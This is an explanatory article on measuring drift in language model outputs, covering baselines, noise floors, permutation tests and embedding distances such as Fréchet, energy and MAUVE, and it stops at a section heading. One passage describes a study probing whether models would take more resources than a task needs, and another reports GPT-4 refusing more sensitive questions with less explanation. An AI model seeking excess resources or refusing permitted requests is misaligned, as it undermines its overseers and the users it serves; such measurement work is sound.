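# Measuring how far a language model's open-ended outputs have moved from a baseline

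## What is compared when a model's behavior is compared with a baseline?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a continuation of whatever text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on their own machines and sell access to them, so most users only send text and get text back. The system that responds can change while its name stays the same, and the responses are often the only evidence a user has of whether it has. Measuring drift means comparing a model's current responses with those from an agreed starting point, the baseline, to find out whether its behavior has moved. For arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, one can count right answers before and after. An essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, so one has to compare two collections of responses instead.

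Much about a model can change while its name stays the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists updates to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and less visible changes, such as different software or hardware to run the model, or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has examples of both kinds. The name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI changed the model behind it at least three times between late May and early August 2026. In February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking its serving software, without changing the weights.

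Changes of that second sort sometimes affect the responses. In August 2025, an upgrade of Anthropic's serving software lowered the quality of some responses from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text, can also affect them. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its coding tool Claude Code less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction lowered the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

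### A model as a distribution over responses

The prompt is the text that a user sends to the model. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Temperature (T) is a setting that sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 60% and 40% at T = 1, the more likely one is drawn about 98% of the time at T = 0.1. The endpoint is the address where a provider serves the model.

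Because of the draws, one prompt can lead to many responses. For a prompt x the model assigns some probability to every possible response y, and this is its output distribution, P(y|x). To get the probability of a whole response, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|x, y₁) × P(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The log probability is the logarithm of such a probability, and it is easier to use for long texts because logarithms are added where probabilities would be multiplied. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, a model from Meta with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, from which users often request responses of 250 tokens. The number of possible responses has well over a thousand digits, so nobody can write down the full distribution, and a customer or an outside auditor has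 to work with samples drawn from it.

An output is open-ended when many different responses would be acceptable and no single one is the correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 queries that people had sent to GPT-4, which gave 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. They had kept only short, non-toxic messages in English, so the three-to-one ratio probably doesn't hold for all use, but open-ended requests are clearly not rare. They also drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time." The responses fell into two visible clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver, and neither metaphor is wrong. When the researchers had 25 people judge which of two responses to the same query was better, the judges often disagreed.

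### Baselines and the people who need them

For a paying customer, the natural baseline is an earlier snapshot, a frozen version of a model that is usually identified by a date. Providers retire old snapshots, and OpenAI tells customers who must move to a replacement to first run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs.

Developers and regulators may compare a model with an earlier version of itself to detect unwanted changes. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a company keeps fine-tuning a released model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) to improve it at certain tasks, and wants to know about large changes in areas it did not mean to affect. In the second, a regulator has certified one version of a model for public use and can access the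 deployed version only through its endpoint. The certified version is the baseline, and the regulator may want to allow no change at all.

Published weights are a third kind of baseline. Anyone with enough computing power can run Llama from the weights Meta released, so a customer who rents it from another company can compare that company's endpoint with the original. Gao and colleagues did this for 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served a different output distribution from the one Meta's weights produce.

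Sometimes the old model is unavailable and only its outputs remain. Leshin and colleagues' monitor sends an endpoint 800 very short requests, stores the responses as a reference, and sends the requests again every few hours for comparison. When the evidence for a change passes a threshold, the latest responses become the new reference. The monitor then measures distance from the responses collected at the last detected change, not from the original ones. This suits an alarm but would not suit a regulator who needs to compare a model with its certified version.

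The choice of baseline determines what a finding means. An endpoint that has served a badly quantized Llama since its first day will look stable when compared with its own earlier outputs, and the problem will show up only in a comparison with Meta's weights. Conversely, a customer may see different behavior from an endpoint that faithfully serves the published weights if the provider served something else last month.

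A comparison also needs prompts. A probe set is a fixed list of prompts sent repeatedly so that the responses can be compared over time. The workload is the mix of prompts that real users send in a given period. Gao and colleagues write this mix as π(x), the probability of each prompt x, so an observer sees prompts and responses distributed as π(x)P(y|x). A probe set keeps π fixed, so any difference must come from the endpoint or from random sampling. In live traffic, π can change, and the responses will then look different even if the model is the same.

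A probe set is a fixed list of prompts, so it can only find changes that affect the responses to those prompts. For example, users had been complaining about Claude Code for weeks before Anthropic's April 2026 fixes, but the company's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Three separate changes had each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. According to InfoQ (2026), one of the faults appeared only in stale sessions, Anthropic's staff were running different builds from the public, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

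### Changed, how far, and for better or worse

When people say that a model has drifted, they tend to mix up three questions: whether its behavior changed, how far it moved, and whether it got better or worse. Take the metaphor prompt again, and suppose, with invented numbers, that a model used to write about rivers 90% of the time and weavers 10% of the time, and now writes about each half the time. Enough samples would show that its behavior changed. One common measure of how far it moved is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This distance doesn't measure whether the new mix is better, which depends on what the reader prefers.

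Gao and colleagues check whether anything changed with a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of responses could come from the same output distribution. If P is the baseline and Q the endpoint, the hypothesis is that P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for the prompts in the probe set. The test has to allow for chance, since two batches from one unchanged model also differ. With enough samples, a sensitive test will also detect differences that no user would care about, so Richter and colleagues set a tolerance ε and test only whether the distance between two distributions of scores is larger than ε. This requires a measure of distance. A drift score is any single number that summarizes how far current outputs lie from the baseline. Gao and colleagues found that the outputs of some providers' versions of Llama were further from those of Meta's weights than the outputs of an entirely different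 language model would have been.

Neither a test for a difference nor a distance shows whether a model's outputs are better or worse than the baseline's. Judging that requires a standard, such as an answer key or a panel of raters, and scoring against a standard usually discards most of the information about the distribution of outputs. Two models can be right equally often and still write very different things, so equal accuracy is poor evidence that nothing changed.

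### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. That July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported measurements of how the model's behavior had changed.

OpenAI offered two dated snapshots of GPT-4, one from March and one from June, and two of the older GPT-3.5. The researchers sent the same prompts to each pair at temperature 0.1 and compared the results. For the mathematics task, they asked whether a given number, such as 17077, was prime, and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. For the programming task, they took 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises, asked for the code only, and submitted each response unchanged to the site's automatic judge. They called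 a response "directly executable" if the judge accepted it, which required the code to pass the site's tests as well as run.

The figures for prime numbers differ between versions of the paper, and both sets still circulate. The July version tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers and reported that its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The October revision added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and reported a fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. A shorter workshop paper by the same three researchers, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, rounds the revised figures to 84% and 51%.

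| Share of GPT-4's responses that were correct | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (July version) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites (October version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code accepted as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removal of non-code text | 52% | 70% |
| Counting "happy numbers," with a request to reason step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers," without that request | 27.0% | 32.0% |

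The composites were added after *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) pointed out that all 500 of the original numbers were prime. On such a test, a model gets full marks by always answering "yes" and none by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composites and found that the March snapshot called almost every number prime, while the June snapshot called almost every number composite. In their view, both snapshots were guessing, and only the guess had changed. Kapoor later speculated in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that OpenAI might have fine-tuned the model on fewer primes after March, which would have changed its default answer from yes to no.

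The revised paper's results for June support them. That snapshot labeled 98.7% of the thousand numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two shares behind it, 49.9% and 48.8%, add up to 98.7%.) Because half the numbers are composite, answering "composite" almost every time gives a score near 50%. The low temperature may have made the flip look larger than the underlying change, since at 0.1 a model that slightly favors "no" answers "no" nearly every time. Chen and colleagues report only the answers, not their probabilities, so how strongly the model favored "no" is unknown.

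The reply's conclusion is slightly too strong for the March snapshot. If that snapshot was also right on 97.6% of the primes in the larger set, its overall accuracy of 84.0% implies that it got about 70% of the composites right, which a model that always guesses "prime" could not do. The two teams had used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random. In Narayanan and Kapoor's range of 1,000 to 20,000, more than half of all composites are even, and only about one in twenty has no factor below 30. So the March snapshot could apparently tell primes from easy composites but not from hard ones, and by June it had lost that ability. The two teams asked the same snapshots the same question but reached quite different conclusions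 because they tested different numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between capability, which a model acquires in long and expensive pretraining, and behavior, which cheap and regular fine-tuning can change at any time. The data fit a change in GPT-4's behavior fairly well, rather than a loss of capability. Its average response to a prime-number question fell from 821 characters in March to fewer than four in June, because it had stopped writing out its steps even though the prompt asked for them. Chen and colleagues' revised paper has a second mathematics task that helps separate capability from behavior, in which the model counts the "happy numbers" in an interval (numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits). GPT-4 did slightly better on this task in June than in March when it wasn't asked for step-by-step reasoning, but its accuracy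 fell by more than half when it was.

A prompt that restored the March score on the June snapshot would settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor held in an October 2023 summary that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability, but their original reply reports no such prompt for the prime-number test. It is late to look for one, because OpenAI shut down the March snapshot on March 26, 2026 and set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the June one (*Deprecations*). The responses that Chen and colleagues published are still available for comparison.

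In the code test, the June snapshot began putting its programs between triple quotation marks, probably so that a chat window would display them neatly, and the judge rejected them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that an attempt to be more helpful had counted against the newer model. When Chen and colleagues stripped out the non-code text, the judge accepted 70% of the June snapshot's programs, up from 10%, while the March snapshot stayed at 52%. The newer model was better at solving the problems but worse at following the instruction to return only code. A programmer who pastes the code by hand would welcome the update, but an automated pipeline that doesn't strip the extra text would fail on most requests.

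Other results from the study also look different depending on the question one asks. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June although 27.9% of its answers changed, because the newer version corrected old mistakes and made new ones. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and gave less explanation when it refused. Whether that is progress depends on whether one thinks the model should answer those questions. Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say" in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

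Narayanan and Kapoor argue that behavior drift can still hurt users about as much as lost capability, because people work hard to find prompts that suit their task and an update can undo that work overnight. Differences in output format can also make the newer model look better than it is. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 inside an off-the-shelf program that searches Wikipedia to answer questions, and its rate of exact matches rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one of the March failures, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the program could not read it because it was not in the expected format.

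## How much do outputs differ when nothing has changed?

Chen and colleagues found that 27.9% of GPT-3.5's answers on a medical licensing exam changed between March and June 2023. Some would probably have changed even if OpenAI had left the model alone, because the same model often responds differently to the same prompt. They also checked how often a version disagreed with itself when asked again, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives their figures as 2.8% and 7.0%. Such a figure is a noise floor, the difference between two samples from the same unchanged model, and it is needed to tell how much of an observed difference is drift.

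### Random draws and rounding errors

Most of the variation at a positive temperature comes from the random draw of each token. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini, through OpenAI's endpoint, and to Llama 3.1 8B, on a local machine. Word overlap in the table is the number of distinct words that two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either.

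| Model | Temperature | Distinct responses, as a share of runs | Average word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

At 0.7, almost every response was new. A model that gave the same response every time would still have a distinct-response share of 0.05 over 20 runs and 0.033 over 30, so Llama's 0.09 means two or three different responses per prompt. This is a small study by one author, so the figures are only a rough guide. Responses can also differ in wording without differing in content. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked each model 15 questions about bird flu, repeating each question 30 times. On a 0-to-1 scale of similarity in meaning, responses to the same question averaged 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for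 Gemini.

Responses to the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

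The order of addition varies because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch, and the fastest order depends on the size of the batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, argued that this is the main reason endpoints vary at temperature 0. Researchers at the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) and got the same result every time, which counts against the popular explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs, but users cannot see or control other people's requests, so the variation looks random to them.

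To find out how much this matters, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. They got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City."

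They fixed this by rewriting the low-level programs that do the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 responses were then identical. But the new programs were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimization. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that most requests don't need exact repetition, while evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests do. Providers thus have little reason to accept this slowdown for every request.

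### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

A rounding error changes the choice of token at temperature 0 only if two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the top-ranked next token of a small Qwen model when it processed a text alone and when it processed the same text in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the leading token had been at most about 5% more likely than the runner-up. When they ran the text alone a second time, nothing changed. (Near-ties also make a prompt sensitive to real changes, so some monitoring methods seek such prompts out.)

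A change rate of 0.19% per token adds up over a long text. If such changes fell at random, a 250-token response would have a 38% chance of containing at least one, and a 1,000-token response would have an 85% chance. After the first change, the two texts can diverge further because each token depends on those before it.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, are especially sensitive to changes in hardware and batch size. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, and the length of its response to a given problem typically had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.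 In one example, the model gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. When the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the variation on that competition vanished, but 32-bit numbers take twice the memory.

Besides batching, outputs can change when a server saves time by reusing intermediate results for text it has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured this effect on 80 multi-step tasks in which a model calls software tools, at temperature 0 and with one request at a time. Repeated runs matched in every token without reuse, but with it, the outputs of Qwen2.5-7B differed from freshly computed ones in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision and in 82.5% with weights quantized to 4 bits. Something similar may explain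 why Nicholson's local Llama varied at temperature 0. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, reuse turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

Rounding errors matter less when tokens are sampled at random. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities and found that the errors mostly affect those between 0.1 and 0.9, so they probably still alter text at positive temperatures. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, judge that sampling has a far larger effect. Anyone comparing texts at ordinary temperatures therefore mainly has to allow for sampling.

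### Building a noise floor

Measuring noise requires first deciding what counts as "unchanged". *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compares different serving programs running the same weights at temperature 0. The DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Repeated runs with any one program mostly gave identical scores. A researcher interested only in the weights might count the 16.6-point gap as noise, but a customer whose provider switched programs would reasonably call it a change, since the answers got worse.

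In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) define noise as the spread across runs pooled from every setup that the person checking considers acceptable, such as several types of GPU. Accepting more setups makes real changes harder to detect. For one Qwen model, pooling two types of GPU made it harder to detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

To build the noise floor, one collects two batches of responses from the baseline, computes the drift score between them, and repeats this many times. Chauvin and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each model they studied. The resulting scores show how large a difference arises by chance. One then computes the same score between the baseline and the new responses. If it is larger than 95% of the scores from comparing the baseline with itself, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

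The batches have to be the same size as those in the real comparison, because smaller batches differ more by chance. The invented model from earlier writes about rivers 90% of the time and weavers 10% of the time. Two batches of 10 responses from it will differ by a total variation distance of 0.10 on average, and two batches of 1,000 by about 0.01, although the true distance is zero.

The noise floor also has to be measured with the same scoring method as the change. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, sent the same safety questions to endpoints repeatedly at temperature 0. For the median endpoint, results differed between repeat runs on 2.8% of the questions scored by a trained classifier, and on 25% of those scored by similarity to reference answers with a cutoff. A 10% change would therefore be striking on the first set but ordinary on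 the second. One endpoint's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of questions, against a noise floor of 2.0%, so its behavior had almost certainly changed. Two model names probably led to the same weights, because their results differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of questions, while repeat runs of each differed on about 10%.

A noise floor measured during a single hour of light traffic may be too low. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's setups, batching made no difference for 512-token texts, but for 384-token texts some batch sizes changed the gap between the top two tokens at more than half of the positions. Kaplan found that scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. It therefore makes sense to spread the baseline runs over different days and, where possible, different machines.

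### A permutation test by hand

If the old model is no longer available, nobody can draw more batches from it. A permutation test gets around this by estimating the spread from the two samples in hand. Suppose one prompt produced responses of 10, 11 and 12 words before an update and 18, 19 and 20 words after it. The averages are 11 and 19, a gap of 8. If the update changed nothing, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and every other way to split the six lengths into two groups of three was equally likely. There are 20 ways:

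| Gap between the two averages, in words | Number of splits |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 3.3 | 4 |
| 2.7 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.3 | 2 |

Only the real split and its mirror image, in which the long responses came first, have a gap of 8. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed, and here it is 2/20, or 0.1. Researchers usually ask for 0.05 or less. The two groups don't overlap, so no other six lengths could give a lower p-value. A two-sided test, which counts changes in either direction, therefore cannot reach 0.05 with three responses on each side. With four on each side there are 70 splits, and the p-value can be as low as 2/70, or 0.029.

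Larger samples have too many splits to list, so software shuffles the labels at random many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Chauvin and colleagues do this with log probabilities instead of lengths. The method works for any drift score and any distribution of responses, but the responses must be interchangeable if the model hasn't changed. They wouldn't be if, for instance, all the "before" responses came from an idle server and all the "after" responses from a busy one. A monitor that repeats the test every hour needs a stricter limit than 0.05.

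### Power, pairing and the choice of prompts

Power is the probability that a test detects a real change. With three responses in each group, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level has no power, however large the change. A finding of "no significant difference" means little unless the tester also states how large a change the test could have detected.

Kaplan measured how much outputs differ between repeated runs by running each of 40 fine-tuned versions and settings twice. The study asked two small models 30 questions, such as whether they would take more resources than a task needs. Each question came in six paraphrases, and another language model classified the answers as aligned or not. The share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected from chance alone.

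The smallest drift that Kaplan's test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. A standard error is the typical chance error in the estimate. An observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 0.05 level, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for this to happen in 80% of tests. The smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a Qwen model that gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. It was 8 to 11 points for a Llama model that gave the aligned answer about 63% of the time, because that model's answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

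Paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so the 180 answers in each run are not independent. Kaplan therefore treats the question as the unit and estimates the uncertainty by drawing 30 questions at random, with repeats allowed, recomputing the drift, and repeating this 10,000 times. Repeated responses to one prompt have the same problem. The thousand responses about Feynman show very precisely how the model answers that prompt, but they are no evidence about how it writes code or refuses a request.

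Pairing by prompt removes another source of noise, the differences between prompts. Suppose three prompts produce responses of 50, 200 and 800 words before an update and 60, 215 and 830 words after it. The average rises by about 18 words. If the second run had used different prompts, the differences between prompts could easily have hidden that rise. Comparing prompt by prompt shows that all three responses got longer, by 10, 15 and 30 words. A permutation test on paired data swaps the "before" and "after" labels only within each prompt. Kaplan cites a 2025 analysis by Wang that found paired comparisons can be several times more powerful than unpaired ones.

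This leaves the question of how to divide a budget between prompts and repeated responses. Let m be the number of prompts and n the number of responses to each prompt from each version. Let σ be the standard deviation of responses to the same prompt, and τ the standard deviation of the true change from prompt to prompt. Then the squared standard error of the average change is

(τ² + 2σ²/n) / m

More responses per prompt shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ is 40 words, τ is 20 words, and one can afford 600 responses from each version:

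| Prompts × responses per prompt | Standard error | Smallest change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 600 × 1 | 2.4 words | 6.9 words |
| 60 × 10 | 3.5 words | 9.7 words |
| 6 × 100 | 8.5 words | 24 words |

The last figure is a little optimistic, because six prompts are too few to estimate τ well. For an average over many kinds of prompt, it is therefore best to use as many prompts as possible. In Kaplan's data, the classifier accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability, which also suggests that adding questions helps more than improving the scorer.

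There are still good reasons to repeat prompts. Two baseline responses per prompt are enough to estimate the noise floor from the same data. If writing and checking a new prompt takes as much work as collecting k responses, the formula gives the best number of repeats as n = (σ/τ) × √k, which is 10 in this example if k is 25. Detecting a change in the mix of responses to one prompt, such as from rivers to weavers, requires many responses to that prompt. If the probe set contains every prompt of interest, as it might for a regulator with a fixed list of certified questions, the τ² term drops out because there are no other prompts to generalize to, and only the total number of responses matters.

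## What does the distance between text embeddings measure?

The permutation test above used response length, which has little to do with content. To compare content, researchers usually start by computing an embedding of each response, a list of numbers from a neural network that gives similar texts similar lists. If the numbers are treated as coordinates, each response is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a batch of responses is a cloud of points. Drift is then some distance between the old cloud and the new one.

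Many of these networks compute a separate list for every token, so researchers have to reduce these to one list for the whole text. Some average the lists, which is called mean pooling, and others keep only the list for the last token. This choice can determine which changes show up in the distance at all.

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

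cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine.

### From averages to whole distributions

The simplest drift score takes the average embedding of the baseline's responses, μP, and the average of the new ones, μQ, and computes the cosine distance between them:

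1 − cos(μP, μQ)

This takes little compute, and it works when most responses move the same way, as they would if a model started answering in French. But an average contains no information about spread. Suppose the embedding has only one coordinate and every baseline response sits at 0. After an update, half of the responses sit at −1 and half at +1, as might happen if a model that used to give balanced answers to a political question now argued for one side or the other at random. Every response has moved, but the average is still 0, so the ordinary distance between the two averages is 0. The cosine is undefined here because both averages are at 0.

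The Fréchet distance adds a comparison of spread:

‖μP − μQ‖² + tr(ΣP + ΣQ − 2(ΣP ΣQ)^½)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one coordinate, the formula reduces to (μP − μQ)² + (σP − σQ)², where σ is the standard deviation. In the example, this is 0 + (0 − 1)² = 1, so the distance now reflects the change.

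The Fréchet distance depends only on averages and covariances, as if both clouds of embeddings were bell-shaped. If half the baseline's responses lie at −1 and half at +1, and the new ones follow a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, the distance is 0, even though the new responses are most common near 0, where the baseline has none. With 384 coordinates, the covariance matrix also has 73,920 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a few hundred responses. There is some evidence that the distance misleads in practice. In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue web texts at increasing lengths. The Fréchet distance to human text fell as the continuations got longer, even though long continuations by such models tend to wander off topic.

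Energy distance avoids the bell-curve assumption by working with pairs of responses:

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X and X′ are the embeddings of two independent responses from the baseline, Y and Y′ are the embeddings of two new ones, and E is the average over all possible draws. If nothing has changed, an old response and a new one are on average as far apart as two old ones, and the terms cancel. This distance is attractive because, as long as the average distances are finite, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical (*Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics*, 2026).

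In the example, every old response is at distance 1 from every new one. Any two old responses are at distance 0 from each other. Two new ones are at the same point half the time and at distance 2 otherwise, so their average distance is 1. The energy distance is therefore 2(1) − 0 − 1 = 1. In the bell-curve case, where the Fréchet distance was 0, the energy distance is about 0.20.

The scale takes some getting used to. If all responses fall at one of two points a distance d apart, and the share at the first point moves from p to q, the energy distance is 2d(p − q)². The metaphor model that went from 90% rivers to 50% would score 0.32d, and half that shift would give only a quarter of the score. (Some definitions take the square root, which makes the score proportional to the shift in a case like this.)

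There are also two ways to estimate the distance from samples. The first averages over all pairs within a batch, including each response paired with itself. This estimate is never negative, but for an unchanged model it is above zero on average. The second leaves out the self-pairs, which removes this bias, but the estimate for an unchanged model can then fall slightly below zero, as Leshin and colleagues note. A permutation test can use either estimate.

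### Comparing clusters

MAUVE, the measure that Pillutla and colleagues introduced, compares how often two sets of texts fall into groups of similar texts. They designed it to compare a model's text with human writing, but it can measure drift if the baseline's responses take the place of the human texts. The steps are:

1. Embed all texts from both sets, by default with GPT-2 Large, keeping the last token's list.
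2. Pool the two sets and let a standard algorithm, k-means, sort the points into k clusters of nearby points. The default k was 500, for 5,000 texts on each side.
3. Count what share of each set falls into each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q.
4. Compare the histograms.

The fourth step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ P(j) log(P(j)/R(j)), summed over the clusters j. It is infinite if R is zero in a cluster where P is not, so MAUVE never compares P with Q directly. It compares each of them with mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points

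(exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c KL(P‖R)))

trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The constant c only stretches the scale and is normally 5. A score of 1 means that the histograms are identical, so, unlike the distances above, MAUVE falls as texts drift apart.

If −1, 0 and +1 each get their own cluster in the running example, the histograms are (0, 1, 0) and (½, 0, ½). They don't overlap, and the area is 1/252, or about 0.004. The score would be the same if the new responses were at −10 and +10, because MAUVE depends on the share of responses in each cluster, not on the distance between clusters.

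| Old responses | New responses | Distance between averages | Fréchet | Energy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | Half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| All at 0 | Half at −10, half at +10 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.004 |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | Bell curve with the same average and spread | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | Depends on the clusters |

Pillutla and colleagues had good evidence that MAUVE measures quality. They asked people to compare texts from eight versions of GPT-2 (four sizes, each with two ways of sampling tokens). The MAUVE ranking correlated at 0.95 with the ranking by how human the texts seemed, compared with 0.83 for the best of the other measures. But telling apart two good versions of a modern model is a different task.

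Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, asked why MAUVE worked, and their answer matters for drift. In theory it estimates a divergence between two distributions over strings, meaning exact texts. In practice it only compares distributions over clusters. Because each string belongs to exactly one cluster, the KL divergence splits into two parts:

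KL(strings) = KL(clusters) + KL(strings within clusters) ≥ KL(clusters)

The second part is never negative, so the cluster divergence is a lower bound on the string divergence. Suppose a model writes "Time is a river" 80% of the time and "Time flows like a river" 20% of the time, and an update swaps the two percentages. The string divergence is 0.83, but the cluster divergence is 0 if both sentences fall into the same cluster.

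The inequality means that if the cluster distributions really differ, so do the output distributions. But the model may still have changed a great deal within the clusters even when the cluster distributions match. In practice, the cluster distribution can be a poor guide to the output distribution. When Pimentel and colleagues estimated each text's probability from its cluster, the estimates correlated negatively with the probabilities GPT-2 had actually assigned.

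Yet this poor approximation made MAUVE work well for its original purpose. Every divergence that Pimentel and colleagues tried matched human judgments better when they computed it on clusters than on strings, and two older divergences did slightly better than MAUVE's area. They concluded that MAUVE "was right for the wrong reasons." People who judge the quality of a text probably don't care much which of two equivalent wordings they get, but clustering also discards that difference for a customer whose software searches the responses for a fixed phrase and who needs to detect it.

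MAUVE scores are also hard to compare across studies. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, computed the score for one model and one dataset while varying the number of texts and clusters. With the usual choice of one cluster per ten texts, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts. A fixed alarm threshold such as 0.9 therefore means little unless one also fixes the number of texts, the number of clusters and the embedding.

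### Two tests built on pairs of responses

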